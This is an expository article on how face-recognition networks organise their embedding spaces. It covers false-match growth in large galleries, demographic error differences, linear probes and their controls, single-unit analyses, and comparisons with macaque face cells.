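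For identification, NIST measures false positives by searching a gallery for people who are not in it. The false positive identification rate is the share of these searches that return any candidate at or above the threshold. According to the Federation, by 2025 the best system searching 1.6 million mugshots returned false positives in 0.3 per cent of such searches and missed 0.05 per cent of the people who were in the gallery. The miss rate was a fifth of what it had been in 2020. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) has since announced first place in NIST's mugshot searches, including one with 12 million people, and says that it cut its errors on visa and border photographs by more than 40 per cent from its 2025 entry. The announcement gives no error rates.

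### Why large galleries produce false matches

Every person added to a gallery is another chance for a stranger to lie too close to the probe. Suppose a system falsely matches two different people with probability f, and that the comparisons are independent. In a search of N people that does not include the right one, the expected number of false matches is N × f, and the chance of at least one is

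1 − (1 − f)^N

A threshold that is very strict for unlocking a phone is far too loose for searching a national database, because the chance of a false match grows with the number of people searched. If f, the chance of a false match in a single comparison, is one in a million, a search of 1,000 people gives a false match one time in 1,000. The chance rises to about 9.5 per cent for 100,000 people and 80 per cent for 1.6 million. A search of 12 million would give twelve false matches on average, so at least one is practically certain.

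The formula can also be used in reverse to find how rare false matches must be. To keep false positives down to 0.3 per cent of searches among 1.6 million people, a single comparison can produce a false match only about once in 530 million times. With 12 million people, the limit is about once in 4 billion. The circle of acceptance around the probe therefore has to shrink as the gallery grows. A smaller circle should also lose more genuine matches, which makes the identification result above more impressive. The system misses fewer people in a search than the best systems miss in one-to-one comparisons of mugshots, so the two tests must differ in their photographs or in how the systems compare them.

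Real searches depart from the formula in two ways. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* warns that some systems do not search by making N separate comparisons, so their false positives cannot be predicted from one-to-one results. The comparisons are also not independent, because a probe in a crowded part of the space is close to many people at once. Even so, when NIST ran more than 331,000 searches for people who were not in the gallery, the wrong candidates tended to score higher in a gallery of 12 million people than in one of 1.6 million, because the larger gallery contained more people who looked like the probe.

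### Crowding and its causes

Nearest-neighbour matching goes wrong when a photograph's embedding is far from those of the same person's other photographs, or when the embeddings of different people are too close together. Poor photographs can cause both errors. Enough blur moves a picture's embedding away from those of sharp pictures of the same person, which produces a miss. Grother shows that two different people can also get a high similarity score, and so be falsely matched, when their faces measure only 32 by 24 pixels.

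Bad pictures probably leave the network too little detail to tell people apart. If it gives nearly the same activations to every grey smudge with two dark patches for eyes, all such smudges will fall in one small region, whoever they show. Grother measured scores and did not plot the embeddings, so the single region is an inference. But high scores between many different people would be hard to explain if their embeddings were well spread out. The remedy for a system's owner is to reject bad pictures before they reach the network, because moving a threshold cannot separate embeddings that lie in almost the same place.

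Turning the head also increases both errors. A profile hides half the face, so its embedding may move away from that of the frontal view. It may also move towards other people's profiles, since embeddings retain some information about pose. The best systems now cope with large turns of the head. Grother placed his own 2004 portrait in a gallery with 12 million other people and searched for it with ten algorithms, using earlier and later photographs. They ranked him first, with a high score, even when his head was turned by 90°. With his hardest pictures, either no algorithm placed him among the first 50 candidates or only one did, in fifteenth place.

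Identical twins can cause crowding even when the photographs are perfect. Their embeddings can be as close as those of two photographs of one person, and then no threshold will accept one twin and reject the other. Grother estimates that 0.7 per cent of Americans have an identical twin, which would be about 84,000 people in a gallery of 12 million. He attributes the remaining high scores between photographs labelled as different people in NIST's largest mugshot search partly to twins and siblings, and partly to clerical errors, where the network correctly matched photographs of one person filed under two names.

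NIST explains that false matches can rise for a group that was scarce in the training data, even when the photographs are excellent. A network trained on few older West African women, for example, learns little about the differences between their faces, so their embeddings crowd together in one region of the space. A single threshold for everyone then covers many more neighbours there than elsewhere. Valentine gave much the same geometric explanation for people's difficulty with faces from unfamiliar groups.

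False match rates differ widely between demographic groups. For the most accurate system in March 2025, the Federation of American Scientists reports a rate of about one in 15,000 for Eastern European men aged 35 to 50 and about one in 50 for West African women over 65. At those rates, a woman in the second group would get about 20 false matches in a search of 1,000 people from her own group, while a man in the first group would get about one false match in every 15 searches of a comparable gallery. Across the ten best systems, the false match rate was on average 23 times higher for West Africans than for Eastern Europeans, and 4.6 times higher for women than for men.

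Some of this may be measurement error. The narrowest groups contain few people, countries photograph their citizens differently, and wrongly labelled visa photographs count as false matches. The chief scientist of one leading company told the Federation that, in practice, it finds racial groups differ by a factor of only about 1.5. Scarce training data is also unlikely to explain the whole difference, as studies disagree about how much balancing the data helps. But there is decent evidence that it matters, since Western systems have done better on white faces than on East Asian ones, and East Asian systems have shown the reverse. Misses vary much less between groups than false matches do, and depend more on the camera, such as whether its exposure suits dark skin.

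### How many dimensions are needed

The 512 numbers that a system stores for a face may carry fewer than 512 independent pieces of information. The intrinsic dimension of a set of points is the smallest number of coordinates needed to locate a point within the set. The handrail of a spiral staircase curves through three dimensions but has an intrinsic dimension of one, because the distance along the rail is enough to locate any point on it. *On the Intrinsic Dimensionality of Image Representations* (Gong, Boddeti and Jain, 2019) estimated that the 512-number embeddings of SphereFace, a forerunner of ArcFace, have an intrinsic dimension of about 16.

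The estimate of 16 dimensions falls within the range of 15 to 22 that Lewis estimated for human observers, but the two methods count different things. It also doesn't mean that any 16 of the 512 axes, or even the first 16 principal components, would be enough to describe the embeddings, because the set of embeddings may curve through many more than 16 dimensions.

With more dimensions, the embeddings of many different people can all be far apart. If embeddings were spread evenly over a sphere in 16-dimensional space, about one pair of strangers in 50 would have a cosine above 0.5. With 64 dimensions, it would be about one in 90,000, and with 512 it would practically never happen. Real faces are not evenly spread, which is one reason false matches happen, but the calculation shows why a system that searches millions of people benefits from more dimensions.

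Kansy and colleagues examined how many linear dimensions identity takes up. They had trained an image generator to draw a face from its embedding alone. They applied PCA to the embeddings of 70,000 photographs, kept only the first 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512 components, and looked at the faces the generator drew from them. With FaceNet, 64 components were enough to keep the person looking the same. With AdaFace, the face kept changing until all 512 were included.

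There is only thin evidence that AdaFace holds eight times as much information about identity. The published pictures show only two people, and Kansy and colleagues judged the likeness by eye. They also used a later public version of FaceNet with 512 numbers, whereas Google's original had 128. A face can look wrong because the generator was not trained on truncated AdaFace embeddings, even if the truncated embedding would still match the right person. Truncating the gallery and probe embeddings in the same way and then counting false matches and misses would test more directly how many dimensions recognition needs.

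## What can be read from the space as a whole?

A recognition program uses an embedding only to measure its distance from other embeddings, but the embedding also contains a good deal of information that was not in the identity labels used in training. From the embedding alone, researchers can tell whether a face is a man's or a woman's, which way the head was turned, how the scene was lit and, less reliably, whether strangers would call the person warm or anxious.

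### Linear probes

The usual tool is a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts an attribute from all the coordinates together. The network's own weights stay fixed. If x1 to x512 are the coordinates of an embedding, the probe calculates

score = w1·x1 + w2·x2 + … + w512·x512 + b

and answers "man" if the score is above zero and "woman" if it is below. Training the probe sets only the weights w and the constant b. To predict a quantity, such as the angle of the head, researchers take the score itself as the answer.

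A linear probe's weights define a direction in the space, and the probe's score rises as a face moves in that direction. A probe that predicts an attribute accurately therefore shows that the attribute varies along some direction. That direction usually mixes many coordinates, so the probe does not show what any one of them responds to.

The readout networks of 1990 were already linear probes in this sense. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced these probes as a general tool for studying deep networks and reported that the categories a network was learning became easier to separate with each successive layer.

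Researchers like simple probes because a powerful classifier can work out much of the answer itself instead of reading it from the hidden layer. But even a linear probe, given 512 coordinates, could memorise almost any labels for a few hundred people, just as a readout unit in EMPATH could have learned birth months. The relevant measure is therefore the probe's accuracy on people it was not trained on.

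### Gender, lighting and viewpoint in one space

Ordinary photographs differ in lighting, angle and much else at once, which makes it hard to know what a probe has picked up. In *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks in the Face of Caricature*, Hill, Parde and colleagues (2018) avoided this problem by using controlled pictures to test networks trained on ordinary photographs. They rendered laser scans of 70 men's and 70 women's heads from five angles, from frontal to 60° to the side, under ambient light and under a spotlight, producing 1,400 images.

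Their main network had 101 layers and 512 output units, and was trained on 5.7 million photographs of 58,020 people. They repeated the tests on a smaller network with 320 output units, trained on about 494,000 photographs of 10,575 people. Every test used heads that were absent from the probe's training data.

| Attribute | Main network | Smaller network | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 98.2% correct | 91.0% correct | 50% correct |
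| Lighting | 95.2% correct | 97.4% correct | 50% correct |
| Viewpoint | 6.3° average error | 7.3° average error | 17° average error |

(The guess for viewpoint is always 30°, the middle angle.) Training had rewarded both networks for giving the same person the same position whatever the light and angle, yet the light and angle were still easy to read. The main network also told the heads apart almost perfectly.

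To see how one space could hold all this information, Hill and colleagues mapped it with t-SNE, a method that reduces many dimensions to two while keeping neighbouring points together as far as possible. The map had a roughly male part and a roughly female part. Within each part, the ten images of each head formed a cluster. Most clusters split into groups by lighting, and within each group the images lay in order of viewpoint. Hill and colleagues call this a nested hierarchy, with identity under gender, and lighting and viewpoint under identity.

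A t-SNE map can make groups look more separate than they are, so the nesting needs support from the full 512 dimensions. The similarity scores give some support for placing lighting and viewpoint inside identity. Two images of the same head scored lower when the light or the angle differed, but for faces at normal strength these effects were small compared with the difference between two heads. The evidence that gender forms a level above identity is weaker. The probe shows that a flat surface can separate men from women, which could be true even if there were no gap between the two groups.

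### What caricatures did to the space

Hill and colleagues then varied how distinctive each head was. Their graphics model represents a head by its differences from the average head in shape and colouring. They multiplied those differences by 1.25 to make a caricature, and by 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25 to make increasingly bland "anti-caricatures". With the originals, this gave 7,000 images.

Recognition was measured as the chance that two images of the same head would get a higher similarity score than two images of different heads of the same gender. A value of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect.

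| Strength of identity | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | 125% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main network | 0.735 | 0.979 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Smaller network | 0.673 | 0.911 | 0.983 | 0.996 | 0.998 |

The original heads left almost no room for improvement, so the caricature advantage appears mainly in the scores behind these figures. Caricaturing made different people's embeddings less similar but hardly changed the average similarity between images of one person. This is close to the exemplar-based explanation of human perception, in which a caricature is easier to recognize because it is farther from other people's faces. Caricatures also lay near the middle of their person's cluster and varied less with lighting and angle. In the main network, the embeddings of a caricature and the accurate face were nearly as similar as those of two accurate images of the same person would be.

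The blandest faces reveal more about how the space is organised. At 25 and 50 per cent strength, many images moved from their own person's cluster into clusters of different people. Each of these mixed clusters contained one gender, one kind of lighting and one viewpoint. So the space had contained information about the picture all along, and this information determined which faces were neighbours once the differences between people became small enough.

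### Personality traits that people ascribe to faces

Gender and viewpoint are facts about the head or the camera. In *Social Trait Information in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Trained for Face Identification*, Parde, Hu and colleagues (2019) probed for the personality that strangers read into a face, which is much more subjective. The experiment did not depend on whether the strangers were right.

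Parde and colleagues chose 280 photographs of 192 white people with neutral expressions. Each of 83 raters, mostly students, judged 70 of the photographs, marking whether each of 18 traits applied perfectly, somewhat or not at all. Parde and colleagues then averaged together traits that raters used in almost the same way, such as "warm", "sympathetic", "trusting" and three similar words, which left 11 traits.

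Parde and colleagues took the embeddings from a 512-unit layer of a network trained only to identify people. They used linear regression to predict all eleven average ratings of a photograph from its 512 activations. They tested the regression on one photograph at a time, after training it on all the others except those of the same person. They scored each prediction by the cosine between the predicted and real lists of ratings. The average cosine was 0.353, compared with 0.078 when they shuffled the ratings among the photographs and repeated the whole procedure 1,000 times.

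A cosine of 0.353 corresponds to an angle of about 69°, so the agreement is loose, though better than chance. Each of the eleven traits could also be predicted better than chance on its own, with "impulsive", "anxious" and "warm" the most predictable. Discarding the 27.5 per cent of units that contributed least to the regression raised the cosine to 0.533. That result is probably too favourable, because Parde and colleagues chose how many units to discard based on accuracy on the same photographs, and compared the result with shuffled ratings for which they had kept all the units.

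Identity training may have little to do with this success. Parde and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Song, Cottrell and others in which a network trained to recognise objects predicted such judgements better than one trained to identify faces. The photographs in that study varied in expression and lighting, which both affect the impression a face makes, so the comparison does not isolate the face itself. But it suggests that a probe could predict trait judgements from many networks that describe pictures well.

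### How attributes arrange people, and photographs of one person

A probe can show whether an attribute can be found somewhere in the space, but not how much it affects the distances used for recognition. In *Attributes Shape the Embedding Space of Face Recognition Models*, Leroy, Mastropietro and colleagues (2025) measured those effects directly, first between different people and then among photographs of one person.

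The comparison between people used photographs of 1,965 celebrities with 40 yes-or-no labels, such as "male", "bald" and "smiling". It included at most one photograph per person for each value of a label, and compared the distances between faces with the same value to the distances between faces with different values. If 60 per cent of same-gender pairs lie within some distance of each other, but only 35 per cent of mixed pairs do, the gap at that distance is 0.25. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is the largest such gap at any distance. It is 0 if the label makes no difference, and 1 if every same-value pair is closer than every mixed pair.

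Most of the 40 labels made a detectable difference in the five networks tested. None came near 1, so no attribute divides faces into separate clusters in the way identity does. This makes Hill and colleagues' top level look more like a lean in the arrangement than a partition. (Leroy and colleagues' own two-dimensional maps also show men and women clearly apart, which is a good reason not to trust such maps on this point.)

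The attributes with the largest effects on distances were those that rarely change from one photograph of a person to the next. Leroy and colleagues measured changeability by entropy. A label that is the same in all of a person's photographs has an entropy of 0, and one that is "yes" in half of them has the maximum, 1 bit. "Male" and "bald" have low entropy, while "smiling" and "mouth slightly open" have high entropy. The rank correlation between a label's average entropy and its effect on distances was between −0.57 and −0.66 in all five networks. One would expect this from training that rewards whatever stays constant about a person, although the training labels did not include baldness.

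For photographs of one person, Leroy and colleagues needed to change a single attribute by small amounts, so they used an image generator with separate controls for pose, age, hair colour, lighting and expression. They also altered brightness, hue and image quality. For each generated image, they recorded the direction in which a tiny change of the attribute moved the embedding, and scaled that direction to length one. If v(e) is the direction at embedding e, and e′ is a nearby embedding of the same person, their "invariance energy" is

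E = average of [1 − v(e)·v(e′)]

The energy is 0 if the attribute moves all the embeddings in the same direction, and 1 if the directions of movement are at right angles on average. High energy counts as invariance because a network is thought to become insensitive to an attribute by crumpling the space, like a sheet of paper, so that the attribute no longer corresponds to any consistent direction.

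FaceNet, AdaFace and ArcFace all had high energy for contrast and lighting and low energy for head angle and age. To check the measure, Leroy and colleagues retrained ArcFace and AdaFace on generated faces in which one attribute varied, using identity labels that trained the network to disregard it. The energy for each attribute was highest in the version retrained on that attribute, which is good evidence that the measure tracks something real. But the measure scales every direction to length one, which discards how far the embedding moved. It would therefore treat an attribute as largely ignored even if that attribute pushed embeddings a long way, as long as the directions were disorderly.

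Lighting was among the attributes that Leroy and colleagues' networks ignored best, yet Hill and colleagues could read it from theirs with 95 per cent accuracy. Differences between the networks may partly explain this apparent conflict, as may the size of the lighting change, since a switch from ambient light to a spotlight is much larger than a tiny adjustment. Directions that mostly differ can also share a small common part, which is enough for a probe with 512 weights to detect the lighting.

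FaceNet depended more on attributes than ArcFace did at both scales. Its Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistics were higher for most labels, and its energy was lower for all eight controlled attributes. The networks' different distance measures do not explain the higher Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistics, which depend only on the order of the distances. ArcFace's margin loss, which pulls each person's photographs tightly together, could explain them, but the networks also differ in design and training data, so the comparison does not isolate the cause. The two networks ranked the attributes in much the same order.

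Networks that recognise people by their whole bodies show a related pattern. *AttriBE* (2026) reports that pose is prominent in their middle layers and fades in the deeper ones as identity becomes clearer, while information about gender stays at a moderate level throughout.

### Turning embeddings back into pictures and words

A probe can only find attributes that someone thought to label, but drawing a face from its embedding can reveal others because a viewer sees the whole face. Kansy and colleagues used their generator to study the content of the principal components as well as their number. When they moved an embedding along the first component, the face mainly grew older or younger. Each later component changed several things at once, and they found these components hard to interpret.

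Choosing directions with the help of labels gave clearer results. The direction for glasses was the average embedding of people with glasses minus that of people without them. The direction for age was the difference between the average embeddings of the oldest and youngest tenths. Moving along such directions changed the age, gender, beard, baldness or glasses of the drawn face fairly smoothly. Some networks' embeddings also allowed small turns of the head, and all allowed limited changes in the smile. Hats in the photographs often reappeared in the faces drawn from their embeddings.

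The generator fills in whatever an embedding leaves out, using what it learned from its training photographs. Kansy and colleagues note that glasses tend to appear as they move a face along the age direction, because older people in those photographs wear them more often. A feature in a single generated image may therefore come from the generator rather than the embedding. A feature is stronger evidence about the embedding if it stays the same when the generator starts from different random noise and disappears when the embedding changes. Kansy and colleagues also judged most of these effects by eye.

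Rubab, Tong and Ross (2026), in *Unmasking Face Embeddings*, made embeddings readable without training a generator or supplying attribute labels. They used CLIP, a model trained on captioned pictures to place each picture near words that describe it. They ran the same photographs through a face-recognition network and CLIP, then calculated the single linear map that best turned one set of embeddings into the other. They could then search a gallery of face embeddings with a phrase such as "a person wearing eyeglasses".

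They scored the searches by average precision, which is 1 if every matching face ranks above every other face. On a collection labelled by age, gender and ethnicity, the best of four recognition networks scored 0.765, against 0.767 for CLIP's own embeddings and 0.289 for a random map. With 22 more detailed queries about celebrities, such as a smiling young woman with blond hair, the figures were 0.542, 0.555 and 0.202. A linear map cannot add information about a person, so the face embeddings must have contained nearly all the information that CLIP's embeddings provided for these queries.

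The map was less general than these scores suggest. When Rubab and colleagues calculated it from the celebrity photographs and applied it to the other collection, the same network's score fell from 0.765 to 0.583. ArcFace's fell from 0.734 to 0.365, not far above a random map's score. The map must have depended partly on features specific to the photographs used to calculate it.

### Controls for a probe that is too clever

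The standard check on whether a probe has merely memorised its answers comes from research on language. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained probes to predict a word's part of speech from a language model's activations. They then gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, the same wherever the word appeared, and trained the same kind of probe on these labels. They call this second task a control task, and define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

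| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| With one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes do equally well on the real task, but the probe with a hidden layer could learn almost any labels, so its success is much weaker evidence about the activations.

The equivalent for faces is to give every person a random label, which a probe can only guess for new people. Hill and colleagues' gender result passes this check easily, and the shuffled ratings in the trait study serve much the same purpose. However, accuracy on a control task depends on the model as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that it fell substantially when the activations came from an untrained model.

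*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that predicting random labels is an unnatural task in which the best strategy is to memorise them. A more serious limit for faces is that random labels do not reveal when a probe is reading a different property that usually accompanies the one on its label. Such a probe can still be highly selective, so *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, goes too far in taking high selectivity to mean that the activations encode the labelled property.

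Suppose that half the people in a collection are women, and that 80 per cent of the women but only 5 per cent of the men wear earrings. A probe that detects only gender, and answers "earrings" for every woman and "no earrings" for every man, is right 87.5 per cent of the time. It will do just as well on new people, and far better than a probe trained on random labels. The problem shows up only when someone tests women and men separately, because within each group the probe always gives the same answer. The trait study may have the same problem. If raters thought women warmer than men, a probe could predict some of the warmth ratings from gender alone.

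Attributes such as hairstyle can correlate strongly with identity in a collection of photographs. In *The Good, the Better, and the Best*, Dias, Pinto and colleagues (2026) trained a linear classifier to decide whether two photographs showed the same person, using only yes-or-no labels and not the photographs themselves. With eight labels about hair, such as "bald" and "bangs", it was right for 79.8 per cent of pairs, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Labels for hats and earrings alone gave 75.1 per cent. In collections like this, encoding hairstyles would help a network trained on identity, and a probe for hair may succeed partly by detecting other characteristics associated with particular people.

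### Decodable is not the same as used

Even if a probe detects exactly the attribute it is named for, that does not show that the network uses the attribute for recognition. Suppose that switching on a spotlight shifts every embedding by 0.05 in one direction, and that nothing else moves embeddings that way. A probe can give that direction a large weight and identify the lighting every time. But if one of two photographs of the same person is taken with the spotlight on, the shift adds only 0.05², or 0.0025, to the squared distance between them, which is negligible compared with a match threshold of 0.5.

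An attribute can also affect the distances without helping recognition. In Hill and colleagues' network, a change of viewpoint made images of the same head less similar, which makes recognition harder. Gender probably helps to tell a man from a woman, but it cannot explain the near-perfect scores in the caricature experiment, since those counted only different heads of the same gender.

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested the distinction in language networks that determine whether one sentence follows from another. They trained some networks only on sentences in the past tense, so that tense could not help with the task. A probe could still tell past from present in new sentences with 82.8 per cent accuracy, compared with 82.9 per cent for networks of the same design trained on an equal number of ordinary sentences. Most of this information came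 from the word representations that the networks started with. When these were random instead, accuracy for networks trained on the full set of sentences dropped from 82.5 to 61.4 per cent, still above the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The equivalent for faces would be training a network on women only and then probing it for gender.

To show that a network uses an attribute, one has to change or remove it and see whether recognition gets worse. Dias and colleagues did something like this during training, by penalising a network whenever a classifier could predict certain attributes from its embeddings. Penalising information about hair lowered average accuracy on five face-matching tests from 84.66 to 84.04 per cent, while penalising hats and earrings raised it slightly, to 84.74 per cent. The loss from hair is only about 0.6 percentage points, though they describe it as large. This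 hints that such networks rely on hair, but it is weaker evidence about networks trained on identity alone, because these networks were also trained to predict attributes of the eyes, nose and mouth.

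## What does a single coordinate respond to?

A linear probe uses all the coordinates of an embedding together, so researchers have to examine the coordinates one by one to find out what each responds to. Neuroscientists face the same problem with single cells in macaque brains, and they have devised a test that would also work on networks.

### The units of a face-recognition network

Parde, Colón and colleagues (2021), in *Closing the gap between single-unit and neural population codes*, recorded the activations of all 512 units in the top layer of a face-recognition network. It had the same number of layers and the same amount of training data as the main network in Hill and colleagues' caricature study. The test pictures were 22,248 ordinary photographs of the 3,531 people in the IJB-C collection. (The preprint, Parde, Hill and colleagues (2020), in *Single Unit Status in Deep Convolutional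 Neural Network Codes for Face Identification*, gives 22,357 photographs in its results but 22,248 in its methods, so the higher figure is probably a slip.)

For each unit, they used analysis of variance to calculate how much of the variance in its activation was due to identity, gender or viewpoint. This method sorts the photographs into groups and compares the differences between the groups' averages with the differences within the groups. If a unit's activation were the same for every photograph of one person but different for each person, identity would account for all of its variance.

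| | Identity | Gender | Viewpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of a unit's variance | 69.1% | 0.45% | 0.20% |
| Lowest and highest unit | 65.7% to 76.1% | 0% to 4.1% | 0% to 1.8% |
| Units with a detectable effect | 100% | 71.5% | 54.7% |
| Prediction from all 512 units | almost perfect | 91.1% correct | 7.35° error |

Every unit separated people well, and no unit separated men from women, or frontal views from profiles, more than slightly. Yet a probe with access to all the units could predict both attributes. (The count of units that respond to gender is probably too high, because the test treated every photograph as independent although many show the same person.)

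The 69.1 per cent figure is somewhat inflated. With only about six photographs per person, people's averages differ partly by chance, so identity would still appear to explain about 16 per cent of the variance in a unit that produced pure noise. The standard correction lowers the average to about 63 per cent, which is still very high.

The variance "due to identity" includes variance due to anything that stays the same across a person's photographs, such as gender, face shape, skin colour or a habitual beard. The result therefore shows that each unit responds to something stable about people, but it doesn't show which traits.

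Parde and colleagues also tested how few units are enough. They drew 50 random sets of units at each size from 256 down to 2, and used each set to compare about 31 million pairs of photographs. On the scale used in the caricature study, where 0.5 is guessing, the recognition score was close to 1 with all 512 units, 0.95 with 16, 0.80 with four and 0.72 with two. It hardly mattered which units they drew. Gender predictions got steadily worse as the sets shrank, and viewpoint predictions were no better than chance with 32 units.

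The correlations between units suggest that small sets work because each unit adds something different, not because every unit repeats the same information. The correlations centre on zero, and 95 per cent of them are weaker than 0.17. But even a score of 0.95 means that, one time in 20, a pair showing two different people outscores a pair showing the same person, which is far too often for searching a large gallery.

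### Attribute directions and unit axes

Parde and colleagues applied PCA to the activations to see where the attributes lie in the space. The directions that distinguish individual people lay mainly within the first 150 or so components. The direction that best separated men from women lay mainly among components 150 to 200, and the direction that best predicted viewpoint lay beyond component 200. When they predicted each attribute from 30 neighbouring components at a time, identity was easiest to predict from the early components, and gender and viewpoint were easiest to predict from the ranges where their effects were largest.

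The position of the gender direction partly reflects how the classifier, a linear discriminant, works. If components are uncorrelated, it weights each one by the difference between the men's and women's averages, divided by the variance within each sex. Suppose the averages differ by 0.1 on each of two components, with variances of 1 and 0.01. The weights are then 0.1 and 10, so the gender direction lies almost entirely along the low-variance component. This may be why the gender direction lies among the late components even though gender also had a large effect on components 2 to 10.

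The axis of the first unit is the direction (1, 0, 0, …), that of the second is (0, 1, 0, …), and so on. Parde and colleagues calculated the cosine between each unit's axis and each principal component. If a unit responded mainly to viewpoint, its axis would lie close to the components that encode viewpoint. None did. For all 512 units, the cosines were spread evenly over the components associated with identity, gender and viewpoint. (The squares of a unit's 512 cosines add up to 1, so a perfectly even spread would make each cosine about 0.044.)

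This even mixing also explains why identity dominates every unit. A component's contribution to a unit's variance is the squared cosine of the angle between them multiplied by the component's variance. If a unit mixes two components equally, and their variances are 9 and 1, 90 per cent of the unit's variance comes from the first. A unit that mixes all the components about equally therefore varies mostly with the early ones, which have the largest variances and carry the identity information.

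Parde and colleagues conclude that a single unit cannot be interpreted as representing a specific attribute. They call the units identity separators and reject "identity-tuned", which suggests that each unit responds most strongly to certain people. In their view the unit axes are arbitrary, because training rewards separating people and any other set of perpendicular axes would separate them equally well. They point out that if an experimenter looked only for strong responses in single units, they would find many units that seem to code identity and none that seem to code viewpoint, and might wrongly conclude that the network had discarded viewpoint.

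The results are more convincing because they held in a second network with a different design. But Parde and colleagues tested only three attributes, so a unit could still align with some other property, such as glasses, if the direction for that property also ran across many components.

*Face identity coding in the deep neural network and primate brain* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2022) reports that only a subset of units in a face-recognition network was selective for identity, and that these units also distinguished new faces. This seems to conflict with the conclusion above, but the disagreement may be due mostly to how selectivity was tested. With 22,248 photographs, even a modest difference between people is detectable in every unit, while a smaller set of pictures or a stricter criterion would pick out only the units with the clearest differences.

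### Why the most exciting picture is weak evidence

Researchers often interpret a unit by finding the image that activates it most. They either look for the photographs that produce the highest activations, or start from a random image and repeatedly change its pixels to raise the activation. They then name the unit after what they see.

Suppose a unit's activation is

a = 2w + 2m + t

where w is the width of the nose, m is how masculine the face looks and t is how far the head is turned, each measured in standard deviations from the average. If we limit the face to a distance of 3 from the average, the strongest activation is 9, for the face with w = 2, m = 2 and t = 1. The picture shows a masculine face with a wide nose, turned slightly to one side. Someone interested in noses could easily label the unit "nose width".

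The label fails on other faces. A feminine face with a wide nose, seen from the front, might have w = 2, m = −1 and t = 0, which gives an activation of 2. A masculine face with a narrow nose, turned well to the side, might have w = −1, m = 1 and t = 2, which also gives 2. The unit responds equally to both faces because the second face's higher m and t offset its lower w.

The most exciting picture cannot reveal this, because it shows all the attributes together without showing how much each one matters. It also shows things that don't matter at all, since a face must have some hair colour and some lighting. The picture is also a rare extreme. If the three attributes vary independently, its activation of 9 is three standard deviations above the average, so we learn little from it about the moderate activations that nearly all photographs produce. Those activations matter just as much for recognition,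 since the distance between two embeddings depends on every coordinate, whether high or low.

In *Face Neurons Encode More Than Just Faces*, Bardon describes pictures that an algorithm called XDream generated to excite monkeys' face neurons, which are cells that respond more to faces than to other objects. The pictures made the neurons fire strongly, but people rated the pictures low on resemblance to faces. Bardon concludes that visual features describe these neurons better than a category such as "face" does.

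It helps somewhat to look also at the picture that excites a unit least. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* (2026) describes neurons in V4, an intermediate visual area, by both the pictures that excite them most and those that excite them least. Many of these neurons responded in a graded way to pictures in between. For the unit in the example, the least exciting picture would be a feminine face with a narrow nose, turned less than average, which would suggest that the unit responds to more than the nose. But two pictures are not enough to determine how much each attribute contributes.

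### Face cells in macaques

Macaques have several small brain regions, called face patches, where cells that respond to faces are concentrated. These patches lie in the inferotemporal cortex, a part of the brain important for recognising objects. Chang and Tsao (2017), in *The Code for Facial Identity in the Primate Brain*, recorded from 205 cells in two monkeys. About half were in the middle face patches (ML and MF), and the rest were in a patch further forward called AM. Earlier experiments had suggested that AM is the last stage of face processing in this part of the brain.

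Chang and Tsao first built a face-space with 50 dimensions. They marked 58 landmarks, such as points along the outline of the face, on each of 200 photographs. The landmark positions describe a face's shape. They then warped each photograph until its landmarks matched the average positions, which left only the colouring and texture, or "appearance". PCA on the shapes gave 25 dimensions, and PCA on the warped photographs gave another 25. People would not naturally name these dimensions. The first shape dimension, for instance, changes the hairline, face width and eye height together.

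The monkeys saw 2,000 artificial faces drawn at random from this space, each for 150 milliseconds. For each cell, Chang and Tsao averaged the coordinates of the faces, giving more weight to the faces that made the cell fire more. This average defines the cell's preferred axis. Most cells fired fastest for faces at one end of their axis and slowest for faces at the other, with a steady change in between. *Temporal multiplexing of perception and memory codes in IT cortex*, a later paper on familiar faces, writes the rule as

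r = c·f + c0

where r is the cell's response, f is the face's list of 50 coordinates, c is the cell's list of 50 weights and c0 is a constant. The unit in the example above follows the same rule with only three coordinates.

A cell's axis usually combined several of the 50 dimensions. The average cell responded detectably to about six of them, and some cells to as many as 17. Cells in the middle patches depended more on shape, and cells in AM more on appearance. Science News' *Brains encode faces piece by piece* gives the example of a cell whose axis combines nose width with eye size, and which would not respond to a change in lip shape.

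Because the responses were roughly linear, Chang and Tsao could reconstruct a face from the cells' responses. Suppose one cell's response is w + m and another's is w − m, where w is the width of the nose and m is another feature. Neither response alone is enough to calculate w, but half their sum equals it. Linear regression can estimate all 50 coordinates from the responses of 205 cells in much the same way. Chang and Tsao fitted the regression on 1,999 of the 2,000 faces, predicted the coordinates of the remaining one and drew the resulting face.

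The reconstructions look very much like the originals, but partly because every point in this space produces a realistic face, even if the coordinates are wrong. A better measure is that the predicted coordinates were closest to the correct face in a set of 40 about 75 per cent of the time, compared with 2.5 per cent for guessing. This shows that the cells together contain a lot of information about the face, but not that any cell's axis has a meaning of its own, since in the example w can be recovered from two cells that both mix it with m.

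### Faces at right angles to the axis

A steady rise in firing along one axis is compatible with several kinds of response, including the kind expected under the exemplar-based theory of face perception. An exemplar cell fires fastest for one face and more slowly as faces get further from it in any direction, whereas an axis cell responds only to a face's position along its axis.

The two predictions differ for faces that vary at right angles to the axis. If u is a change at right angles to the weights c, then c·u = 0, so

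c·(f + u) = c·f + c·u = c·f

and the response of an axis cell stays the same however large the change. An exemplar cell should respond less as the face moves away from its preferred face. In the example unit, making the nose one standard deviation wider and the face one standard deviation less masculine is a change of this kind, because 2 × 1 + 2 × (−1) = 0.

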